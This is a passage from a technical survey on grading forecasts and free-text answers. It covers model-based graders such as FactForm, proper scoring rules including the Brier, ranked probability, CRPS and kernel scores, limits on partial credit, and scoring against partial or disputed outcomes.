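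Some answers cover only part of what the question asks for. The reference answer can be incomplete too. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end. A strict comparison with this reference would mark an answer that gave only the end as correct, and might mark a complete answer as wrong.

### How close is close enough for a number?

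Numerical answers need a tolerance. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 345 forecasting questions whose outcomes are known, accepts a number if it is within 10% of the true value, a range if it contains the true value, and a timeframe only if it matches exactly. It uses a model grader only for yes/no and multiple-choice answers whose wording differs from the listed options.

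A fixed percentage margin is simple, but how strict it is depends on the quantity being forecast. With a 10% margin, a forecast of 3.3% inflation passes if the true figure is 3.0%, which is sensible. But if an exchange rate seldom moves by 10% in a month, a forecaster can usually pass a month-ahead question by repeating today's rate. If the true value is zero, only an answer of exactly zero passes.

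The choice of unit can also change whether a forecast passes. Suppose a forecaster predicts 12°C and the actual temperature is 10°C. The forecast is 20% too high and fails. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 53.6°F and the outcome is 50°F, a difference of about 7%, so it passes. Question writers can avoid this by setting the margin for each question in its own units, such as "within 1°C".

If any range that contains the outcome counts as correct, forecasters have an incentive to give very wide ones. Statisticians have a proper scoring rule for ranges that removes this incentive. For a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. A wide range therefore scores worse than a narrow one when both contain the outcome. The exact-match rule for timeframes is too strict,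 since a forecast that misses by a day scores no better than one that misses by a year.

### FactForm, a grader for incomplete references

Feng and colleagues designed a grader called FactForm for questions whose reference answers are incomplete or out of date. They first studied the mistakes of earlier model graders by running four of them twice on up to 427 answers and looking for verdicts that changed between runs. "Cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were the least repeatable, while decisions between right and wrong were far more stable.

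Of the answers a grader marked as impossible to judge, 79 to 89% were correct, depending on the grader. Dropping these answers or counting them as wrong would therefore mostly hurt people who were right. The percentages are rough because each grader marked only 9 to 28 answers this way.

FactForm works in three steps. First, a language model reads the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a second call to the model condenses the results into a short factual note. Neither call includes the answer, so the model cannot look for facts that support it. FactForm uses the same note for every answer to the question.

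Next, the model reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with five fixed fields:

- whether the answer commits to one candidate
- how it compares with the references
- whether the note supports or contradicts it
- whether it is correct according to the model's own knowledge
- whether it includes a false statement about the very thing the question asks

Finally, a program looks up the score in a fixed table. The model skips any field it doesn't need, so the note never affects the score of an answer that matches a reference.

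| What the form shows | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, with no choice between them | 0.25 |
| Equivalent to a reference, or more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Coarser than the references, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items asked for, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
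| Different from the references, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, if the model thinks it correct, is unsure or thinks it incorrect |

A false statement about what was asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The model also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and this estimate makes up a tenth of the final score. Easily confused verdicts have fairly similar scores in the table, so switching between "equivalent" and "coarser" changes an answer's score only a little.

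After fixing the form and the table, the researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers that five systems, including ChatGPT and Bing, gave to trivia-style questions. People labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm clearly disagreed with at least one of three other model graders, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. The researchers weighted these 400 answers to represent all 998.

The next table shows results on the 384 answers that people labelled correct or incorrect. Lenient error is the average score a grader gave to incorrect answers. Strict error is the average amount by which a grader's scores for correct answers fell short of 1. BEM and PEDANTS are small programs that other researchers had trained to recognise equivalent answers. The three model graders received the references but no note.

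| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Word overlap | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Model grader, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Model grader, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Model grader, right or wrong only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
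| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

Exact matching did much worse than in the pilot study, probably because the pilot's models were told to be concise, while chatbots often reply in whole sentences. One test answer was "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." The right-or-wrong model grader also rejected it, because the references still named Cleveland. FactForm's note confirmed Columbus, and the answer got full marks.

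FactForm had the lowest average error and met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Its advantage came from rejecting fewer correct answers, since its lenient error was higher than that of all three other model graders. Removing the note raised the average error to 0.087. Keeping the note but having the model give a probability directly, instead of filling in the form, raised it to 0.092.

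The note can also lead to wrong grades. One question was which number on the Beaufort scale of wind strength is a gale. The right answer is 8, but the note loosely described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted "9".

FactForm's advantage depends on having poor references. On answers that the dataset marks as correct, the right-or-wrong grader had a lower average error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). The advantage also depends on the grading model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm did no better than the simpler graders on the answers that all of them scored.

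Ordinary answer matching is probably good enough for forecasting questions like those in OpenForesight, because they have recent references and a named source. Adding a note from Wikipedia could even make the grading worse. For example, if Ukraine changed its prime minister again before the grader ran its search, the note might contradict a forecast that was correct at the deadline.

The test also provides little evidence about how much credit broad or incomplete answers deserve. Only about 1% of answers were coarser or partial ones that the note didn't settle, so changing their scores of 0.85 and 0.6 barely affects the results. Answers with several candidates were about twice as common. People accepted 69% of them, so a score of 0.25 looks harsh for trivia. It makes more sense for forecasts, where anyone can improve their chances by naming more people.

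### Scoring the confidence in one answer

Once the grader has marked an answer right or wrong, one way to score the forecaster's confidence in it is the ordinary Brier score. Chi and colleagues do this for multiple-choice questions, using the forecaster's confidence in the selected option.

This score is proper for any given answer, but the forecaster also chooses the answer. Suppose the most likely option has a 40% chance. A forecaster who selects it and honestly reports 40% has an expected score of 0.24, while one who selects an impossible option and reports 0% is certain to get a perfect score of 0. Chi and colleagues also report accuracy, which would reveal this strategy when their Brier scores alone would not.

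Chandak and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the Brier score for questions with many possible outcomes. This version adds up the squared differences between the forecaster's probabilities and what happened, over every possible answer. They ask for one answer with a probability *q* and treat all other answers as having a probability of 0. If the answer is right, the only difference is on that answer, and the sum is (1 − *q*)². If it is wrong, the forecaster loses *q*² on the answer given and another 1 on the true outcome, which had a probability of 0. Subtracting each sum from 1, so that higher is better, gives

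right: 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q* − *q*²

wrong: 1 − (*q*² + 1) = −*q*².

Now suppose the answer has a true chance *p* of being right. The expected score is

*p*(2*q* − *q*²) + (1 − *p*)(−*q*²) = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster should report the true chance. An honest report then has an expected score of *p*², which is highest for the most likely answer. The forecaster with the 40% candidate can expect 0.16, and the one with the impossible answer gets 0. An overconfident forecaster who claims 80% when the true chance is 40% can also expect 0, the same as someone who gives no answer.

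*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used an equivalent formula as a training reward. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost the squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). As before, this gives 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The paper proves that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its honest probability. In the main experiment, training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% for training on correctness alone).

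The same method works with other proper rules, but only if their penalties are limited. The logarithmic score's penalties have no limit, and adding 1 point for a correct answer doesn't make up for them. With natural logarithms, an honest forecaster with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. An honest attempt has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above about 65%.

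All these proofs concern the chance that *the grader accepts the answer*, which may differ from the chance that it is true. If a grader rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, a forecaster who is 90% sure should report 72%. A grader that accepts broad answers brings back the reward for vagueness. Answering "a member of the current government" at 95% would have an expected score of 0.90, compared with 0.16 for naming Svyrydenko at 40%. Accepting Melbourne for Moonee Ponds is reasonable for trivia, but with forecasts the grader needs to enforce the level of detail the question asks for.

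The score also gives forecasters little reason to attempt hard questions. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.0025. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. They then added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected score of the same guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so forecasters still get the highest expected score by reporting their actual confidence.

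### What a single guess leaves out

A single guess leaves out much of what a forecaster knows. Suppose Ann gives Svyrydenko a 40% chance, a second candidate 35% and a third 25%. Ben also gives Svyrydenko 40% but has no idea who else might be chosen. They submit the same name and probability, so they get the same score whatever happens. If the second candidate wins, both lose 0.16, even though Ann thought that candidate was nearly as likely as Svyrydenko.

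Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters should ideally list every answer they consider possible, but they leave this for later work. Their formula extends easily to several answers with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. The score is twice the probability given to the correct answer, minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. If no answer is correct, the first term is 0. With one answer, this is the same score as before.

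Ann's squared probabilities add up to 0.345. She would score 0.455 if Svyrydenko wins, 0.355 if the second candidate does and 0.155 if the third does. If her probabilities are accurate, her expected score is 0.345, compared with Ben's 0.16. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, because each answer adds *p*² minus the squared error in its stated probability. They can't gain by adding names that have no chance.

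The method requires the answers to be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues found that models often exceed this limit. When they asked their trained model for several answers to the same question, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 1 on familiar types of question but to more than 1 on others. The scoring rule already penalises totals above 1, since at least some of the probabilities must be too high.

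Duplicate answers are a more serious problem. A forecaster could list ten descriptions of Svyrydenko, such as her full name, her surname and her current post, at 10% each. If she wins and the grader credits all ten, the score is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, although the maximum should be 1. If she loses, the forecaster loses only 0.1. The grader therefore has to merge equivalent answers and add up their probabilities before applying the formula. This also requires answer matching, but the grader is comparing the forecaster's own answers with each other, so it can be done before anyone knows the outcome.

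## How can a near miss earn credit without rewarding dishonest forecasts?

The scores described so far treat all wrong answers alike. If two countries sign a trade deal in June, a forecaster who predicted July scores no better than one who predicted December. It seems fairer to give some credit for a near miss, a wrong or incomplete answer that comes close to a clear outcome. But the obvious way to do this rewards forecasters for reporting forecasts they don't believe.

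Suppose the countries are certain to sign this summer, and a forecaster gives June a 40% chance, July 20% and August 40%. The grader uses a credit table, which lists the credit each answer earns for each possible outcome. The right month earns 1, a neighbouring month 0.6, and a month two away nothing. Naming June or August then earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 on average. Naming July earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the forecaster does best by naming the month they consider least likely.

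Letting forecasters spread their probability over the months doesn't help. If the grader averages the credit in proportion to the stated probabilities, the honest forecast earns 0.55, a weighted average of the 0.52, 0.68 and 0.52 earned by naming a single month. No weighted average can beat the best single month, so the forecaster still earns the most by claiming to be certain of July.

### Scores for several outcomes

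The multi-category Brier score, from which the score for single guesses derives, adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes:

Brier = Σ (*p*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ)²,

where *p*ⱼ is the probability given to outcome *j*, and *o*ⱼ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Yang and colleagues use this rule, divided by the number of outcomes. It is strictly proper but ignores distance, so a misplaced 30% costs the same in a neighbouring month as in a distant one.

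When the outcomes have a natural order, the ranked probability score takes account of distance. Instead of asking whether the countries signed *in* each month, it asks whether they had signed *by the end of* each month, and adds up the Brier scores for these yes/no questions:

RPS = Σ (*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ)²,

where *P*ₖ is the total probability of the outcomes up to *k*, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the actual outcome is among them and 0 if not. The sum leaves out the last outcome, because by then both numbers are always 1.

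The honest forecaster gives 40% to a deal by the end of June and 60% to one by the end of July. The penalty is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if the countries sign in June, 0.32 if they sign in July, and 0.52 if they sign in August, so the expected penalty is 0.48. If the same forecaster claimed to be certain of July, the penalty would be 0 if that was right and 1 if it was wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.80. The honest forecast therefore does better under the ranked score, which still penalises someone who is certain of July less than someone who is certain of June when the outcome is August.

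For quantities such as temperatures and prices, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same with every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most *x*, *y* is the true value, and the bracket is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular rule in meteorology for quantities of this kind. When a forecaster gives a single number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the true value. A forecast of 12°C when the temperature turns out to be 10°C gets a penalty of 2 points, or 3.6 in Fahrenheit. Switching to Fahrenheit multiplies every forecaster's penalty by 1.8, so it can't change who did better, as it can with a 10% margin.

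### Kernel scores

All three rules belong to a larger family called kernel scores, which work with any suitable measure of distance between outcomes. If *d*(*j*, *k*) is the distance between outcomes *j* and *k*, and outcome *i* happens, the penalty is

*S* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *d*(*j*, *i*) − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ *p*ⱼ *p*ₖ *d*(*j*, *k*).

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. On its own, it would favour putting all the probability on July, as average credit does. The second term is half the average distance between two outcomes drawn at random from the forecast. It offsets the first term's penalty for spreading probability by just enough to make the honest forecast the best one.

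*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) lists the distances that produce familiar scoring rules. Counting the steps between ordered outcomes gives the ranked probability score, and taking the absolute difference between two numbers gives the CRPS. Setting the distance between any two different outcomes to 1 gives half the multi-category Brier score. The logarithmic score is not a kernel score.

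The distances can also come from a credit table, with each distance equal to 1 minus the credit. In the example, neighbouring months are then 0.4 apart, and June and August are 1 apart. The table shows what the forecaster can expect from three different reports.

| Report | Average credit (higher is better) | Average distance in months | Multi-category Brier score | Ranked probability score | Kernel score from the credit table |
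|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% (honest) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Certain of June | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Certain of July | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Average credit and average distance both favour a forecast that gives July 100% probability. The three proper rules favour the honest forecast. The Brier score ranks the all-July forecast last, while the two proper rules that account for distance rank it second.

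### How generous can a credit table be?

Not every credit table works in a kernel score. If the credit for a neighbouring month rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.192, while that of a forecaster who claims to be certain of July is only 0.16. The credit for near misses is now too high for the second term to offset.

To find the limit, suppose the forecaster believes the probabilities *q* but reports *p*. Subtracting the expected penalty of the honest report from that of the actual report leaves

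−½ Σⱼ Σₖ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ)(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) *d*(*j*, *k*).

The score is proper if this is never negative for any *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if it is also zero only when *p* and *q* are equal. In the example, if a neighbouring month earns credit *c*, a forecaster who moves probability *t* from June and *t* from August to July changes the expected penalty by *t*²(3 − 4*c*). The forecaster therefore loses by moving it when *c* is below 0.75 and gains when *c* is above 0.75.

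Waghmare and Ziegel show that a kernel score is proper exactly when the outcomes can be placed as points in space so that the *squared* distance between any two equals *d*. June and August must then be 1 apart, and July must be √(1 − *c*) from each. Three such points exist only if the two equal distances add up to at least 1, so *c* can again be at most 0.75.

At exactly 0.75, the triangle collapses into a line with July halfway between June and August. A forecaster who is certain of July then gets the same score as one who gives June and August 50% each, whichever month turns out to be right. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) prove in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* that a kernel score is strictly proper if and only if no two different forecasts always get the same score. So the credit for a neighbouring month has to stay below 0.75.

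A penalty that grows with the square of the distance is exactly at this limit, because a one-month error receives a quarter of the penalty for a two-month error. This rule rewards a forecast only for being right on average, so forecasters have no incentive to report how uncertain they are.

The limit also depends on the number of outcomes. If neighbouring months earn credit *c* and all other wrong months earn nothing, the limit on *c* is 0.75 with three months, about 0.62 with four, 0.55 with six and 0.51 with twelve. A credit of 0.6 is therefore safe for a question covering three months but not for one covering six. Letting credit fall evenly with distance across the whole list, as in the ranked probability score, is safer because it works for any number of outcomes.

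A computer can check any table by testing whether the expression above can ever be negative. If the expression can be negative, multiplying all the partial credits by a small enough positive number will fix the table. The credits must also be symmetric, so that answering June when the outcome is July earns as much as answering July when the outcome is June.

### Outcomes linked in a network or hierarchy

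Many outcomes, such as cities, can't be ordered along a line. Suppose a peace summit has a 40% chance of being held in Geneva, 35% in Zurich and 25% in Vienna. If it is held in Geneva, a forecaster who named Zurich still got the country right. These outcomes form a tree in which Europe branches into Switzerland and Vienna, and Switzerland branches into Geneva and Zurich.

Researchers often score such forecasts by counting the links between the forecaster's top answer and the truth. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) uses a tree of this shape to prove that the method is improper. Geneva is two links from Zurich and three from Vienna. If a forecaster believes Vienna has a 36% chance and each Swiss city 32%, the honest top answer is Vienna, with an expected distance of 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 links. Putting Geneva on top instead gives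 0.32 × 2 + 0.36 × 3 = 1.72, so the dishonest answer earns a better expected score. Averaging the distance over the whole forecast is also improper, for the same reason as in the example of the trade deal.

Hilfiker and colleagues propose two kernel scores for networks. One of them, the Resistance score, treats each link as an electrical resistor and measures the distance between two outcomes by the resistance between them. Outcomes joined by many short routes are therefore closer than those joined by a single route. The score is the ranked probability score when the outcomes form a chain, and a multiple of the Brier score when every outcome is linked to every other.

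On a tree, the Resistance score is the sum of the yes/no Brier scores for all the branches, so it is easy to work out by hand. The summit has four branches: Geneva, Zurich, Switzerland and Vienna. If the summit takes place in Geneva, the honest forecast scores 0.6² + 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.61. If it takes place in Vienna, the same forecast scores 1.41, because it also favoured the wrong country.

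The Diffusion score spreads both the forecast and the outcome along the links, like heat through metal, and then sums the squared differences between them. The user chooses how long the spreading lasts. With no spreading, the score equals the Brier score. With a lot of spreading, it mainly measures whether the forecast put the right total probability on each cluster of closely linked outcomes. Hilfiker and colleagues recommend the Resistance score for trees and other sparse networks. The Diffusion score is safer for large, dense networks, where the resistance between two points may depend mostly on how many links each point has.

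The researchers tested their scores on a simulated epidemic in a social network of 34 people. The task was to identify who had started the outbreak from a snapshot of who was infected. They kept the 852 simulations that reproduced the snapshot exactly and used them to calculate nearly exact probabilities for each possible source. They then compared these probabilities with four estimates.

Two of the estimates were clearly overconfident. Counting links from the top answer gave both of them 0.920, the same as the best estimate, and gave a better-calibrated one a worse score of 1.221. All the strictly proper scores ranked the two overconfident estimates last. These included the ordinary Brier score, which ignores distance, so propriety exposed the overconfidence, not sensitivity to distance. The researchers chose this snapshot and these estimates to illustrate their point.

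A larger test compared ten image classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories form a tree. The Resistance score ranked the classifiers almost exactly as the Brier score did, and its rank correlation with the simple error rate was 0.99. A popular measure that averages the tree distance of a classifier's top five answers had a correlation of −0.07 with the error rate. It placed one of the most accurate classifiers last, probably because that classifier put nearly all its probability on its first answer and ranked the rest almost arbitrarily.

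Sensitivity to distance made more difference on single pictures. For a photo of a tabby cat, one classifier gave "tabby" 59% and all cats together about 70%. Another gave "tabby" only 31% but all cats together about 83%. The first classifier did much better on the Brier score (0.22 against 0.75, where lower is better), while the second did better on the Resistance score (1.02 against 1.37, where lower is also better). Such differences may largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but forecasting tournaments often have far fewer, so the choice of rule could decide the ranking.

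### Partial credit for a single guess

When the forecaster gives only one answer and a probability *q*, the single-guess score is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the grader can also award a credit *w* between 0 and 1, the natural extension is

2*wq* − *q*².

Let *m* be the credit the forecaster expects for an answer. If the forecaster reports *q*, the expected score is 2*mq* − *q*², or *m*² − (*q* − *m*)². The forecaster should therefore report *q* = *m* and name the answer with the highest expected credit.

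The reported number is then the credit the forecaster expects, not the probability that the answer is correct. With the original credit table for the trade deal, the best report is "July, 68%", which has an expected score of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for "June, 52%". A reader who sees "July, 68%" will think July is likely, although the forecaster gives it only a 20% chance. The rule is still honest in a narrow sense, because the forecaster does expect 68% credit. Anyone who publishes such numbers should therefore label them as expected credit.

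Partial credit also affects how specific answers are. In the summit example, if a wrong city earns nothing, "Geneva" has an expected credit of 0.40. "Switzerland" has a 75% chance of being true. If a true but vague answer earns credit *c*, the expected credit for "Switzerland" is 0.75*c*, which is higher than Geneva's when *c* is above 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.53. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues designed for trivia questions, gives 0.85 to some answers that are less specific than the reference. At that rate, "Switzerland, 64%" has an expected score of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for "Geneva, 40%".

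0.53 is also the chance of Geneva given that the summit takes place in Switzerland. In general, a forecaster will name the specific answer only if this conditional chance is higher than the credit for the vague one. No fixed credit suits every question, since the conditional chance may be 90% for one and 10% for another. The credit also has to fall as answers get broader. "Europe" is certain to be true here, so it would have a higher expected score than "Geneva" with any credit above 0.40.

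Asking forecasters for a full list of probabilities removes the temptation to be vague. Hilfiker's Resistance score lets them put probability on a broad category such as Switzerland as well as on single cities. The table shows the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%.

| Report | Expected Resistance score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Geneva 40%, Zurich 35%, Vienna 25% | 0.84 |
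| Switzerland 75%, Vienna 25% | 1.13 |
| Switzerland 100% | 1.25 |
| Geneva 100% | 1.45 |

The vague answers do better than a false claim to know the city, but the honest list beats them all.

### Should a near miss count at all?

Some statisticians think forecasters should get no credit for coming close. The best-known dispute is about football, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. In *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules*, Constantinou and Fenton (2012) argued that the scoring rules used in earlier studies were inadequate because they ignored this order, and recommended the ranked probability score.

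Constantinou and Fenton supported this with five invented matches, each with two competing forecasts. In the most contentious one, the home team wins. One forecast gave a home win 57%, a draw 33% and an away win 10%, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. They preferred the first because it put more of the remaining probability on the draw. It would also have been more useful to someone betting against an away win. The first forecast gets a slightly better ranked probability score (0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better), but the second gets better Brier and logarithmic scores because it gave the actual result a higher probability.

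In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) objected that nobody can tell from one result which forecast was better. If the true chances were 60%, 20% and 20%, the forecast with those probabilities was perfect, whatever the result. And even if a home win had been certain, the ranked probability score would still favor the forecast with 57% because of the probability it placed on a draw, which could not happen. For the bettor, Wheatcroft would score the probability of an away win separately, as a yes/no forecast.

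Wheatcroft argues more broadly that we learn almost nothing from a home win about how likely a draw was, so a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. The logarithmic score is the only proper rule with this property.

Two simulations supported this view. In each, one forecaster always knew the true probabilities and a rival did not, and Wheatcroft measured how often each rule gave the perfect forecaster the better average score. One simulation used the five invented matches, and the other used probabilities derived from the betting odds on 39,343 real matches. The logarithmic score generally ranked the perfect forecaster higher most often. When the two forecasters were very similar, the Brier score also did so more often than the ranked probability score.

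The logarithmic score has a built-in advantage in such a test, because the difference between two forecasters' scores measures how much more probable one forecaster's probabilities make the observed results than the other's do. Statisticians have long known that this comparison is the most efficient way to tell which of two known sets of probabilities produced the data. The simulations are good evidence for using the logarithmic score to find a perfect forecaster, but real forecasters are all imperfect. Wheatcroft acknowledges this and leaves for future work the question of which imperfect forecasts to prefer.

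Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, gives a medical example with three grades of disease. The patient is healthy, and two models each give this a probability of 25%. The first puts the remaining 75% on the middle grade, and the second puts it on the most severe. The Brier and logarithmic scores treat the two models as equally good, but a doctor who relied on the second could do much more harm. The ranked probability score gives the second model twice the penalty.

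Galdran also tested the rules on heart scans and retinal photographs. He removed the predictions that each rule scored worst, and the remaining predictions improved fastest with the ranked probability score and a modified version of it. But he measured the improvement with statistics that penalise distant errors more, so the test favoured rules that do the same.

Galdran's modified version of the ranked score shows that a reasonable-looking change can make a rule improper. He disliked the ranked score's preference for symmetric forecasts. When the middle grade is correct, the score prefers a forecast of 30%, 40%, 30% to one of 45%, 50%, 5%, even though the second gives the correct grade a higher probability. His version adds up the absolute errors in the cumulative probabilities and then squares the total. In the trade deal example, before any rescaling, a forecaster would expect a lower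 penalty for claiming certainty in July (0.80) than for giving the honest forecast (0.93).

Wheatcroft is right that closeness to a single outcome doesn't make a forecast more accurate. The logarithmic or Brier score is better for finding out whose probabilities are closest to the truth. But if a forecast that is off by a month is more useful than one that is off by a year, a score that ignores distance will sometimes pick the less useful forecaster. Under any proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, so a proper rule that takes distance into account doesn't reward dishonesty.

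### Similarities between free-text answers

In forecasts of months or football results, everyone knows the possible outcomes and their order. In free text, forecasters write their own answers, and the true outcome may not be on anyone's list. Someone also has to decide how similar the answers are.

An open list is the smaller problem. The formula of Chandak and colleagues, extended to several guesses, can include partial credit as well. If *c*(*j*, *k*) is the credit that answer *j* earns when *k* is correct, and *i* is the true outcome, the score is

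2 Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *c*(*j*, *i*) − Σⱼ Σₖ *p*ⱼ *p*ₖ *c*(*j*, *k*),

where higher is better. This is a kernel score turned into a reward. The grader only needs to compare the forecaster's answers with the outcome and with each other, so nobody has to list every possibility in advance. Forecasters can leave some probability unassigned, though this makes the condition on the credits slightly stricter. In the example with three months, the limit falls from 0.75 to about 0.71.

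The second term also deals with duplicates. A forecaster might list ten descriptions of the right person at 10% each. If the grader recognises that they are equivalent, every credit in the second term is 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for one correct answer at 100%.

Putting partial credit only in the first term, and still subtracting the plain sum of squared probabilities, would be a mistake. Forecasters would then score best by reporting each answer's expected credit instead of its probability. For the trade deal, they would report 52% for June, 68% for July and 52% for August, which add up to 172%.

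The similarities are harder to get right. *A-VERT* (2025) describes a common method, in which a language model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Because these credits come from points in space, they always satisfy the condition for a proper score. But two answers with similar wording or subject matter can have similar vectors even if one is right and the other wrong. For example, "The countries will sign in June" and "The countries will not sign in June" differ by only one word.

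A model grader that reads both answers together can detect the "not". But if it rates each pair separately, its ratings may not form a valid table. It might give 0.8 to June and July, 0.8 to July and August, and 0 to June and August. Each rating looks sensible, but together they reward false certainty in July. The grader's ratings therefore need the same check as any other credit table, and often need to be scaled down.

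In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with scores that people have given to texts and look for the proper scoring rule with the smallest average squared difference from those scores. In their experiments, the resulting rule matched human preferences better than earlier proper rules for text. People's judgments of what deserves credit can therefore shape the score without making it improper, but the rule has to depart from those judgments where they would reward misreporting.

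The grader should rate how similar the answers are before the outcome is known. A grader who already knows that the countries signed in June might decide that July was close enough for one forecaster and too late for another. The grader can rate every pair of answers as soon as the forecasters submit them, and later needs to add ratings for the true outcome only if nobody named it.

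## What should be done when the outcome is partial, disputed or unknown?

Giving credit for near misses works only if the outcome is clear. When it isn't, a forecasting site can record a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. But an outcome of 0.5 can mean three things.

A predicted event may only partly happen. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that the prediction market Polymarket could mark only one of them "True". Counting the result as half a win for each would have been more accurate.

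The graders may be split. For example, ten people who watch the same televised debate could divide five to five on whether a candidate lied, because they disagree about what counts as a lie.

Sometimes nobody knows the outcome, such as whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040. A value of 0.5 then means only that the outcome is unknown.

### Scoring a forecast against a fraction

Let *w* be the recorded fraction. The simplest way to score a forecast *p* is to put *w* in place of the usual 0 or 1 in the Brier score, which gives (*p* − *w*)². If the forecaster expects *w* to be *m* on average, the expected score is

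(*p* − *m*)² + the variance of *w*.

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best report is *m*, the expected fraction. Suppose a government has promised to close two coal plants this year, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance that both close, 30% that only one does and 20% that neither does. The best report is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is the expected share of the promise kept. Like the expected credit for a near miss, it is not a probability, and it differs from the chance that both plants close (50%) and the chance that at least one does (80%).

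The alternative is to score the forecast against yes and against no, and then average the two scores in proportion to *w*:

*w*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *w*)*p*² = (*p* − *w*)² + *w*(1 − *w*).

The extra term doesn't depend on *p*, so the best report and the ranking of forecasters on any one question are the same under both methods. But the scores can differ a lot. With *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5, the forecast gets 0.16 under the simple formula and 0.41 under averaging.

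The extra term adds the same amount to every total when everyone answers the same questions, but it can change the ranking when forecasters choose their own. Suppose Ann answers ten questions with clear outcomes and has a mean Brier score of 0.20. Ben answers ten questions that all resolve at 0.5 and forecasts 50% on each. He beats Ann under the simple formula, with a perfect 0, but loses to her under averaging, with 0.25.

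Ben deserves the 0 if the events did half happen, because 50% was exactly right. If nobody knows what happened, he deserves 0.25, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. The simple formula would still give him 0, which is a better score than he would get if the answer were known to be yes or no.

When graders split, the right scoring method depends on what the forecasters were asked. If they had to predict the share of a panel that would say yes, that share is the outcome and the simple formula is right. If the votes are only evidence about a hidden fact, averaging is right, but the weight should be the probability of yes given the votes, which can differ from the share of yes votes. For example, two of three graders might say yes, where each of the three is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability of yes is then 80% if yes and no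 were equally likely beforehand, but only 31% if such events happen one time in ten.

### Uncertain observations in weather forecasting

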